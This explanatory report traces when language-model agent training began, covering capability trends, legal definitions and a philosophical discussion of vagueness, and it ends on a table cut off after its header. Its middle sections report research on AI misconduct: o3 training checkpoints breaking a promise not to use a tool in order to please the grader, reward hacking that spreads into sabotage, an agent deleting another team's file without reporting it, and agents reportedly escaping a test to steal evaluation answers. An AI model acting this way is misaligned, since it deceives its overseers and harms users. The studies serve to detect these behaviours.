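From 2019 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's series goes back far enough to include models that only continued text, years before any company sold an agent. Every model has a time horizon, even if it is only a few seconds, and the definition sets no minimum for an agent. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Models can have each of these to different degrees, as with the dimensions of agency that governance researchers use.

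The closest thing to a break is the faster growth that began around 2024. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it estimated that horizons had been doubling every 4.3 months since 2023, or growing about sevenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the recent rate higher, at tenfold a year. It links the faster pace to spending on RL and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a sizable share of all computing power and can no longer grow so much faster than the rest.

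The timing fits, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. But developers were also improving their pretraining data, mid-training and scaffolds in those years. METR's data doesn't show how much each of these contributed, because it covers finished models from several companies, and each model differs from the last in many ways. The effect of a scaffold is the easiest to isolate, since testers can run the same model in two different scaffolds. When METR changed its testing software, the switch accounted for only a small part of the change in its estimates. Over a longer period, scaffolds could still have had a larger effect, like the one SWE-agent's commands had on GPT-4 Turbo.

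Isolating the effect of RL requires comparing the same model before and after it, as in the experiments with the Nebius model and Kimi-Dev. Even that comparison has become harder to interpret, because mid-training already includes worked reasoning that prepares the model for RL, according to Lambert's lecture on current training methods, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). Lambert says it is unclear whether any company still has a base model with almost no ability to reason step by step, and that RL now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. If the explanation in *METR Time Horizons* is right, growth should be slowing about now.

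A sudden rise in the curve could also come from the way METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks which take people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder. Counting back from o3's 110 minutes at one doubling every seven months puts the best models in the 2 to 30 minute range between about 2022 and early 2024, when chat assistants and tool calling appeared. A jump in that period would therefore be weak evidence that something new had begun. The speed-up after 2024 is harder to explain this way, because by then each further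 doubling required more improvement.

METR's measurements are too imprecise to show small jumps. The margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and could double the 80 per cent horizons. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Real freelance projects

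All of METR's original tasks can be scored automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that RL works best on such tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. It gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

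This looks more like a jump than METR's curve does, partly because a project counts only if all of it is good enough. If a project has 20 steps that must all go right, raising the success rate per step from 83.2 to 95.7 per cent raises the share of finished projects from about 2.5 to about 41.5 per cent. Real projects are less tidy, but a moderate gain in reliability can produce a large gain in finished work. OpenAI had been training models to browse for well over a year by October 2025, when agents still failed almost every project in the index.

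### Did later versions of o3 try harder to please the grader?

Besides worrying about agents' abilities, people worry that an agent will pursue an aim its developers didn't intend. Training might instil such an aim at an identifiable moment.

A model's aims are hard to observe. A model that repairs the averaging function because the user wants it repaired writes the same code as one that repairs it to pass the unit tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call the second model a reward-seeker. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, and they measured it by changing those beliefs and observing whether the behaviour changed too.

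Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and transcripts of company meetings. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in Python code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Python treats both kinds of mark the same, so neither makes the code better. If the first copy mostly writes single marks and the second mostly double, the model is following the grader's preference over leadership's. The documents describe only these preferences and never show a model complying with them, because the model might then just imitate the example.

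Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An early version of the method also failed. Its documents described only one party, and the models inferred that if that party liked a style, the others probably did too.

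The size of the effect is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader favors the style) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A gap of zero means that swapping the preferences made no difference. The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

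They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single RL run. The run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, 144 in all, to cover three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents.

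A second experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
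|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late version recalled that leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, and reasoned that the grader would run unit tests. It made the promise and then used the tool. The gap between the early and late versions also appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

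This is good evidence that the tendency grew during the run, but much weaker evidence that it began then. Even the early version broke its promise more often when the grader rewarded finishing. On a separate set of tests, the early and late versions each reasoned openly about the grader in about 30 per cent of transcripts. The comparison is between stages of training rather than types of task, so it doesn't show whether multi-turn tasks caused the increase. The increase was smaller and less certain on the researchers' main agentic coding test than on short Python problems. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied a single run, mostly with short tasks.

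They suggest that developers could use the method during training, as an early warning that a grader is rewarding something unintended. But the warning would be about a change in the model's motives. It could come long after the model's first tool call, or in a model that was trained only on single answers and has never made one.

### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

RL makes a habit more common if it appears more often in high-scoring attempts, whether or not it caused the high scores. Suppose that in the earlier example of eight attempts at the averaging function, both passing attempts and one failing attempt began by reading the unit tests. Their advantages (+1.73, +1.73 and −0.58) add up to +2.88, so training makes the model more likely to read the tests first.

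Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It describes the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

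A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 episodes, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 episodes of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 episodes if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks can raise the score in every environment, so this habit gets up to 10,000 episodes of practice in both cases. Variety therefore reduces practice of the narrow tricks that compete with the general habit, without giving the habit itself any more practice. Trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it benefits in the same way as long as the graders reward it. The two strategies lead to different behaviour only where a grader can be fooled or is wrong.

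*Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, reached a similar hypothesis. In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if the base model is very unlikely to reason that way. When that initial likelihood and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates the conditions in which such reasoning takes over from those in which it doesn't. This is the closest any of this research comes to a definite threshold. To use it, an engineer would need to know how likely the base model was to reason about reward and how varied the training tasks really were.

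According to Lambert, developers now run agentic RL across about a million environments. Projects such as CodeGym and KAT-Coder-V2.5 added variety to help skills carry over to new tasks. If the prediction is right, this variety also makes reward-seeking more likely. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training rather than levels of variety.

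### Cheating on coding tasks

Reward hacking is easier to observe than reward-seeking. An agent reward hacks when it gets a good score without doing the task properly, for instance by editing the averaging function's unit tests so they always pass.

In November 2025 MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on some of the coding environments Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do harmful things that no one had rewarded, including attempting sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chats but left much of the bad behavior in agentic tasks. When the researchers instead told the model during training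 that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehavior mostly disappeared. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy only partial because later research found that it can still have undesirable effects.

Learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's general conduct this much. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments that allowed cheating. The models then cheated in new environments with a different structure, but didn't show the egregious misalignment that Anthropic had seen.

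The largest public comparison of finished models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, came out in December 2026. It lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), a user asked an agent to free space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. The table combines figures from the tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

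| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8 |

Every model in the table can work as an agent, so the differences in cheating rates can't separate agents from assistants. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated the least of the eight, yet it is one of the most capable agents on sale, so a low rate doesn't mean a model lacks agent training. The rates more likely reflect how well each developer closed loopholes in its environments and trained against cheating afterwards. They can also change quickly. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 METR found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6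 Sol, cheated more than any other public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. The two tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A low rate of misbehaviour doesn't prove good motives, since a model that pursues high scores may also behave well when it recognises a test. Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the American standards agency, searched old test records for agents that had cheated, and warned that its figures reflect what its search tool detected, not absolute rates for any model.

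Cheating can also have serious consequences when a model has no long-term plan. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Even then, their goal was just to pass that evaluation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as increasingly centred on scoring well, but "still somewhat incoherent". Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on coding tasks but not in conversation.

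*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that cheating depends on the situation. It reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, 70 per cent still cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. These differences came from what the agents had read, with no further training. A tester who saw only the change in behaviour could easily mistake it for the result of a new round of RL.

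## At which point could an engineer have said that agent training had begun?

An engineer could have dated the start of agent training by any one of seven plausible signs: the first RL update, the first tool in a training episode, a horizon longer than one step, actions that make lasting changes, agent trajectories in the training data, a stated purpose of building agents, or a measured level of autonomy. Depending on the sign, agent training began as early as 2020 or as late as 2026.

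The developers did not apply these tests, so this report infers the verdicts below from what they reported, and some are open to dispute. A false alarm is training that passes a test but that few people would call agent training. A miss is training that fails a test but helped produce a model that could act over several steps.

Nakano and colleagues took their RL method for WebGPT from a 2020 project that trained a model to summarize text. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a software library for training agents. One of its examples uses GRPO to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model whose instructions begin "You are a calculator agent."

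| Test | Earliest clear case | Date | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RL update | the summarizing model | 2020 | InstructGPT, which gave one answer per episode | the best WebGPT model, which used no RL |
| First tool in a training episode | WebGPT's browser | December 2021 | the calculator agent in *AgentTune* | RLEF, where test results arrived without a tool call |
| Horizon above one | WebGPT's browsing | December 2021 | GLM-5's tool-assisted problems, which its developers classed as reasoning | Kimi-Dev's single-turn RL |
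| Lasting changes | Composer's training on customers' sessions | March 2026 | a completion model rewarded when programmers keep its suggestions (hypothetical) | DeepSWE, which worked in temporary containers |
| Agent trajectories in the data | WebGPT's human demonstrations | December 2021 | Toolformer's texts, with unconnected tool calls | DeepSWE, which began RL without imitation |
| Stated purpose | OpenAI's plan for a "computer-using agent" | by May 2024 | OpenAI's "Agents" team, when it worked on o1 | WebGPT, which OpenAI presented as question answering |
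| Measured autonomy | GPT-4, in trials on realistic autonomous tasks | 2023 | PaLM, an agent through prompting alone | OpenAI's browsing models before October 2025 |

Most of the dates are publication dates, so the training itself happened somewhat earlier.

The first RL update is the easiest event to put a date on, because an algorithm either changed the weights in response to a reward or did not. In the *AgentTune* library, all RL training goes through one function, so an engineer would need to check only one place. But the date is little help in identifying when agent training began, because every chatbot trained on human ratings also had a first RL update.

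The tool and horizon tests agree on WebGPT but disagree on RLEF, which had a horizon of up to three turns and no tool calls. A calculator agent that makes one call and then answers passes both tests, though it only does arithmetic. Raising the minimum horizon to ten turns would exclude the calculator agent, but also RLEF and any short software repair.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between actions that acquire information and actions that modify the environment. Using a calculator or a search engine only acquires information, so a test for lasting changes could exclude trivial cases, but the result depends on how long a change has to last. When WebGPT quotes a passage, its browser stores the extract until the end of the episode for use in the final answer. An edit to a file in a sandbox also lasts until the episode ends, while an edit to a customer's project can last for years. The table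 uses the strictest reading, under which a change must outlast the episode. A looser reading would move the earliest case from 2026 back to 2021.

Deep research does not meet the strict version. In the Sequoia Capital interview about ChatGPT agent, Isa Fulford called deep research "read only", but ChatGPT agent could in theory buy a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user was satisfied. ChatGPT agent's training may be an earlier case than Composer's. Edward Sun said that the virtual machines used in training all visited the internet, and Casey Chu described problems with real websites, but neither said whether the model had changed anything on those sites.

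An engineer could identify agent training by looking for trajectories in the data for imitation and mid-training, but not for RL, where the model produces its trajectories during training. DeepSWE's developers started with bug reports and tests, so someone who inspected only that data would have found no record of an agent at work. It is also uncertain when agent training began, because the project that trained GPT-2 on a household game may be older than WebGPT.

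A project's stated purpose can be a misleading guide to whether it trained an agent. WebGPT was one of the first language models trained with RL to take long sequences of actions, but it came out of an effort to make answers more truthful. In their paper on it, Nakano and colleagues thank Dario Amodei for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy in language models. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, counts any software that calls a language model at least once as an agent. By that definition, anyone who trains a model to sort email in a program can claim to be building an agent.

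Measured autonomy reflects what a model can do, whether or not agent training caused it. PaLM could complete long household tasks in a text game after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Training can also begin long before agents do well on measures of autonomy. OpenAI's training of browsing models was well under way while agents were still failing almost every project in the Remote Labor Index. Using autonomy to date the start of agent training also requires choosing how much autonomy is enough.

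### Four hard cases

WebGPT, RLEF, Kimi-Dev and deep research are hard to classify because each passes some tests and fails others. The table leaves out measured autonomy, which has no agreed threshold. It covers Kimi-Dev only up to the end of its RL stage, before the model was trained to imitate Claude's trajectories.

| Test | WebGPT | RLEF | Kimi-Dev | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL update | in one version | yes | yes | yes |
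| Tool in an episode | yes | no | no | yes |
| Horizon above one | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Lasting changes | no | no | no | no |
| Agent trajectories | yes, from people | no | yes, in mid-training | not disclosed |
| Stated purpose | no | yes | yes | yes |

All four used RL, as ordinary chatbots do, and none made changes that outlasted the episode. No two have the same results on the other tests. Counting the passes wouldn't settle the question, because someone would first have to decide whether a tool matters more than a purpose.

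*Kimi-Dev* also shows why sandboxes are weak evidence of agent training. Its RL stage could use more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, but they ran tests only after the model had given its single reply. The number of sandboxes therefore indicates how much code the developers were testing, but not whether a model was deciding what to do next.

The uncertainty about deep research differs from the uncertainty about RLEF. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases. A relative borderline case has an answer, but the available evidence can't settle it. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but calculating his body mass index may help. In an absolute borderline case, no investigation could settle the question, because the word doesn't determine an answer.

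Deep research in May 2024 is a borderline case. OpenAI had a "deep-research" dataset, but Reuters could not find out what was in it. The training logs, if published, would probably show whether OpenAI was already rewarding a model for browsing.

RLEF is closer to an absolute borderline case. Gehring and colleagues published the rewards, the number of turns, the prompts and the results, so more logs would not resolve the disagreement over what to call it. They introduce the work by discussing language models "deployed as agents", but the same fixed loop would count as a workflow under Anthropic's guide for developers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes borderline cases as doubtful cases that give rise to competing verdicts.

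People can stop investigating too early if they mistake a relative case for an absolute one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. Similarly, some of the uncertainty about when OpenAI began training agents comes from secrecy rather than from vagueness in the word "agent".

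### The argument that agent training never began

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that nobody could ever have said that agent training had begun:

1. Training Codex to continue code in 2021 was not agent training.
2. If some training is not agent training, one small change does not turn it into agent training.
3. A series of small changes leads from the training of Codex to the training of software agents in 2026.
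4. Therefore, the training of software agents in 2026 is not agent training.

The third step is well supported. Developers replaced human ratings with unit tests, allowed three attempts instead of one, let the model request the tests itself, and moved from short problems to whole repositories. The formula for the advantage could stay the same throughout. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sun said the same algorithm had worked for o1's reasoning, deep research and then ChatGPT agent. An engineer present for every change could honestly have described each one as a routine extension of the last.

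This question is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. *Vagueness*, an article for a Routledge companion to the philosophy of language, explains the puzzle by pointing out that a big change is a series of small ones.

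The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must form an ordered series on a scale relevant to the word, such as the number of grains. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end of the series but not the other.

*Kimi-Dev* contains a real series of this kind. The researchers ran the model as an agent with no agent fine-tuning, after a single update to its weights, and after training on 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,016 of Claude's trajectories. If they had added one trajectory at a time, nobody could plausibly have said which one began agent training.

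### Why the argument fails

The second premise, that a small change never makes the difference, is false. Philosophers call a term tolerant if it still applies after small changes like these, and the premise implies that "not agent training" is tolerant no matter how many small changes accumulate.

One reason to reject the premise is that the argument also works backwards. Training Composer 2 to work in a complete virtual machine was agent training, and removing one turn, one tool or one task would not have changed that. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that training Codex in 2021 was agent training too. The two conclusions can't both be right, so this kind of reasoning is unreliable in either direction.

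The philosopher George Boolos gave another reason to reject such a premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childhood. If a child is always still a child one day later, then someone who is a child at one day old is still a child at 36,500 days, or about 100 years. Anyone who sees this can reject the premise without knowing when childhood ends. Likewise, the sceptic's premise implies that if rewarding single answers is not agent training, neither is rewarding 300 turns of work in a repository.

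The history of agent training is also less gradual than the growth of a heap of wheat. Going from one turn to two is a difference in kind because it lets a result from outside the model affect what the model does next, whereas going from 40 turns to 41 changes almost nothing. The horizon test is therefore less arbitrary than picking a number of turns or trajectories. It still doesn't make "agent training" precise, because people can accept that the change is real and deny that it was the start of agent training.

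In ordinary logic, if the second premise is false, some particular small change turned other training into agent training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several ways of dealing with this awkward consequence.

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate, because the boundaries depend in an unknowable way on how everyone uses the words. On this view, knowledge requires a margin for error, so an engineer can know that a project is agent training only if slightly different projects are agent training too. An engineer whose project was just past the boundary could correctly say that agent training had begun, but only by luck.

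Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making "agent training" precise. One definition might require a horizon of two, another a horizon of ten and a choice of tools. They count a statement as true if it is true under all of these definitions. Under every definition, some step was the first, so it is true that agent training had a first step. But that step differs between definitions, so no particular step can truly be called the first.

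Degree theorists allow statements to be partly true. Suppose that the statement "this is not agent training" falls from completely true (1) to completely false (0) over 100 equal steps. A common rule scores each link in the sceptic's chain as 1 minus the drop in truth:

1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The argument is so persuasive because each link is almost completely true. But the small losses of truth add up over 100 links, taking it from a true statement to a false one.

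Contextualists believe the boundary moves with the context. In one version of this theory, a person who works through the series step by step eventually switches from "not agent training" to "agent training", and at that moment becomes inclined to reclassify some of the cases just before the switch. Something similar may have happened in the OpenAI interviews. Once the company was selling agents, Chu traced the computer-use project back to 2017, and Fulford presented early browsing experiments as the origin of an agent. These accounts may reflect where the speakers drew the line in 2025 more than what they would have said at the time.

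The theories differ on logic, but the clear cases are the same under all of them. Codex's next-token prediction in 2021 was not agent training, whereas the Nebius project in 2025 was, because it rewarded a model for repairing repositories with commands it chose itself. The difficulty of saying exactly when agent training began doesn't put either case in doubt.

The sceptic is therefore right that nobody could name the exact step at which agent training began, but wrong to say that it never did. An engineer could truthfully have said, "It hadn't begun when we trained Codex, and it has now."

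### What could each engineer see?

Agent training could have clearly begun without a particular employee being able to tell. Whether there was a fact to report is a separate question from whether someone in a given job could see it, or whether colleagues would have accepted the description. The clear cases show that there was one, but whether an employee could see it depends on how a company divides its work.

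The best evidence comes from public software for training agents and from staff accounts, but the large companies' own systems may work differently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), for example, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how it used RL to train Codex. What follows is partly inference from these sources.

**An RL infrastructure engineer**, who maintains the software that updates the weights, could miss the change entirely. In the system that Luo and colleagues built, the software that runs the agent is separate from the software that trains the model. The training side receives each call to the model as a separate record with an input, an output and a reward. They give the example of an agent that answers a question by searching a collection of documents, which takes two calls:

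- The input is the question, and the output is a search query.
- The input is the question and the passages found by the search, and the output is the answer.

A separate step divides the credit for the final result between the two calls. Each record then looks like a single-turn episode, with one prompt followed by one output, so an existing single-turn algorithm can process it. The records don't have the alternating mask that usually identifies a multi-turn episode.

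Other systems separate the two sides in different ways. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the training software exchanges jobs and results with a separate server over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. Developers can add new types of task without changing the training code. *Polar* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its model and records the tokens that pass through. It accepts requests in the formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it works even with agents whose code the researchers can't edit. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), developers connect an agent to the training system by changing only the web address where it sends requests.

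A company with such a system could move from mathematics problems to software repositories while its infrastructure engineer kept working on the same code. The engineer might still notice that some episodes took much longer than others, or that the company needed far more sandboxes, but neither would show whether a model was choosing its own actions.

An environment builder is in the best position to apply the tool and horizon tests, because they write the tools, limit the number of turns, decide what gets a reward and reset the sandbox after each attempt. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), the environment includes the entire scaffold of an existing coding agent, and training changes only the model inside it. The builder therefore handles nearly everything that makes the system an agent in the product sense.

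An engineer who builds an environment, especially at an outside supplier, may not know whether the company uses it for training at all. Someone who only keeps the containers running knows even less, because Kimi-Dev's containers did much the same job for single answers as they would have for an agent's final patch.

When a model learns by imitation, a data engineer can see much of what it is being taught by reading the training data. Anyone who read samples of the synthetic interactions in Kimi-Dev's mid-training data would have seen an agent opening files and deciding what to do next.

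For RL, the person preparing the data may see only a list of tasks. Sun said the tasks for ChatGPT agent included finding obscure answers on the internet. Such a task is written as a question with a known answer, so it could just as easily be used to quiz a chatbot. In the Sequoia Capital interview about deep research, Josh Tobin called high-quality datasets one of the hidden keys to the project's success. So the people who prepared the data could be essential to training an agent without being able to tell from the data that they were doing so.

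The contractors who recorded WebGPT's demonstrations had an even narrower view. Nakano and colleagues thank people hired through Upwork and Surge AI. Their instructions emphasized relevant, coherent answers with trustworthy sources, so a contractor could reasonably have described the job as writing answers with references.

An evaluator sees what a model can do but not necessarily how it learned to do it. Someone who had only Kimi-Dev's scores as an agent from before and after its RL stage could have concluded that the developers were moving away from agents. But a short period of imitation training then turned the model into a good agent.

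In practice, these four jobs often overlap. Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman jointly led WebGPT, wrote the code and ran all the data collection and experiments. Three colleagues built the infrastructure for training and running the models, two provided computer security and one worked on networking. Any of the four leaders could have applied every test except the one for measured autonomy.

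The same was true of OpenAI's later teams. Fulford said in the Sequoia Capital interview that deep research had three or four researchers for most of its existence, and Chu put the computer-use team at about six to eight people. Sun said that product engineers helped to train ChatGPT agent and researchers helped to deploy it. The people at the centre of these projects knew what they were training. Seeing only one job's share of the work is more of an obstacle for everyone else, and at companies that divide the work more strictly.

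Job titles and project names don't necessarily help outsiders recognize agent training. The OpenAI job description that reportedly introduced the term "mid-training" refers to a stage that may or may not include agent trajectories. Fulford said the team had presented the ChatGPT agent training run as a "minimum shippable de-risk", mostly for internal public relations. An employee who heard only that description would not have known the run was training an agent.

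### Would colleagues have accepted the description?

In 2021 a member of the WebGPT team could have truthfully said, "We are using RL to train a model to choose a sequence of browser actions." The training code would have confirmed this, and the training also fits the definition of agentic RL that Zhang and colleagues proposed four years later. But the engineer might still have had trouble persuading anyone that agent training had begun.

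An engineer who said of WebGPT, "We have begun training agents," would probably have had to explain the claim, because a colleague could have accepted every technical detail and still called the system a better search tool. Nakano and colleagues treat their work mainly as a way to answer questions. They put earlier research that used RL to control web browsers in a separate category because it automated other tasks.

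By the second half of 2024, fewer people at OpenAI would have disputed that agent training had begun. Tobin rejoined the company around August and, in an interview about six months later, recalled becoming interested in "some of our agentic efforts, including this one", meaning deep research. People may not have used that wording at the time. The Decoder, citing The Information, described two kinds of agents that OpenAI was working on. One would control a device to move data between documents or complete expense reports, and the other would gather public data or book flights on the web.

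A member of deep research's small original team could probably have said during 2024 that its agent training had begun, and colleagues would probably have agreed. The evidence doesn't support a more precise date.

*Kimi-Dev* calls the first three stages of Moonshot's method "Agentless training", after the Agentless workflow, so an engineer there who called them agent training would have seemed to contradict the team's own term. Yet the paper's title presents those stages as preparation for software agents, and the mid-training data already contained agent interactions. Colleagues could reasonably have accepted or rejected the engineer's description at that point, but they would have had little reason to dispute it after the model began to imitate Claude's trajectories.

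By 2026, engineers could call training "agentic" much more easily. Developers use the main training function in the *AgentTune* library, `create_agentic_trainer`, for both the calculator example and systems with several agents. Someone training a model to do arithmetic could therefore cite the function's name as proof that agentic training had begun.

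## Could a rule be written that such an engineer could apply?

An engineer could apply a rule about something that a training run records, such as the maximum number of turns in an episode, but would have to guess what a rule about "agent training" covered. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, both select models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Neither law contains either kind of rule.

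### How laws and proposals define an agent

Kimi-Dev at the end of its RL stage is a useful test for definitions, because it was still a poor agent but needed only 100 agent trajectories to become a much better one.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain other outputs. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can also designate individual models as posing such a risk. Recital 111 lists factors for the Commission to weigh, including the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". In its guidance on agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

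Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Kimi-Dev's mid-training alone took about 6.5 × 10²² operations. Adding the pretraining of its base model brings the total well past the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission would have to judge whether the model was autonomous enough to designate, and an engineer could not look up the answer in advance.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". This sets no minimum level, so the definition includes code completion. The law's main duties concern "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used for RL count equally toward that total whether the model is solving mathematics problems or repairing repositories. Kimi-Dev is far too small to reach the threshold.

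Two proposals go further and try to separate agents from safer systems. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world and estimate the probability of answers to questions. They describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- affordances, the range of actions open to a system
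- goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others
- intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning

A system is agentic if it has affordances, intelligence, and goal-directedness. Affordances depend largely on how the system is used, intelligence is an ability, and goal-directedness usually comes from training. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a model to predict human text does not make it goal-directed, but instruction tuning and RL from human feedback typically do.

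Kimi-Dev was goal-directed by this standard, because RL had rewarded it for patches that passed tests. Its affordances were narrow, since it could only write a patch or a test, but connecting it to a command line would have widened them without changing its weights. An engineer who looked only for goal-directedness would also have to count InstructGPT and most later chat assistants as agents.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having other software carry out the answers. No training record could rule that out. But their description of the permitted system is easier to check than their definition of an agent. An engineer can see whether a model outputs anything other than probabilities, or whether its training objective depends on interacting with the real world. Almost every AI product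 on sale would fail these checks, though, including ordinary chatbots.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes keeping "Tool AI" while prohibiting systems that combine very high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so. The definition therefore includes abilities that a developer has not yet brought out. Kimi-Dev arguably met it before its developers had finished making it an agent, because training on 100 trajectories is a small change.

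People could disagree about what counts as "easily". Aguirre lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although Auto-GPT had put it in a loop two years earlier, presumably because that setup was too unreliable to count. Another problem is that Aguirre's scheme requires a national authority to approve the safety plan for a model strong in all three respects before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's autonomy. The developer would have to forecast it.

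| Text | Basis of the definition | Kimi-Dev after its RL stage |
|---|---|---|
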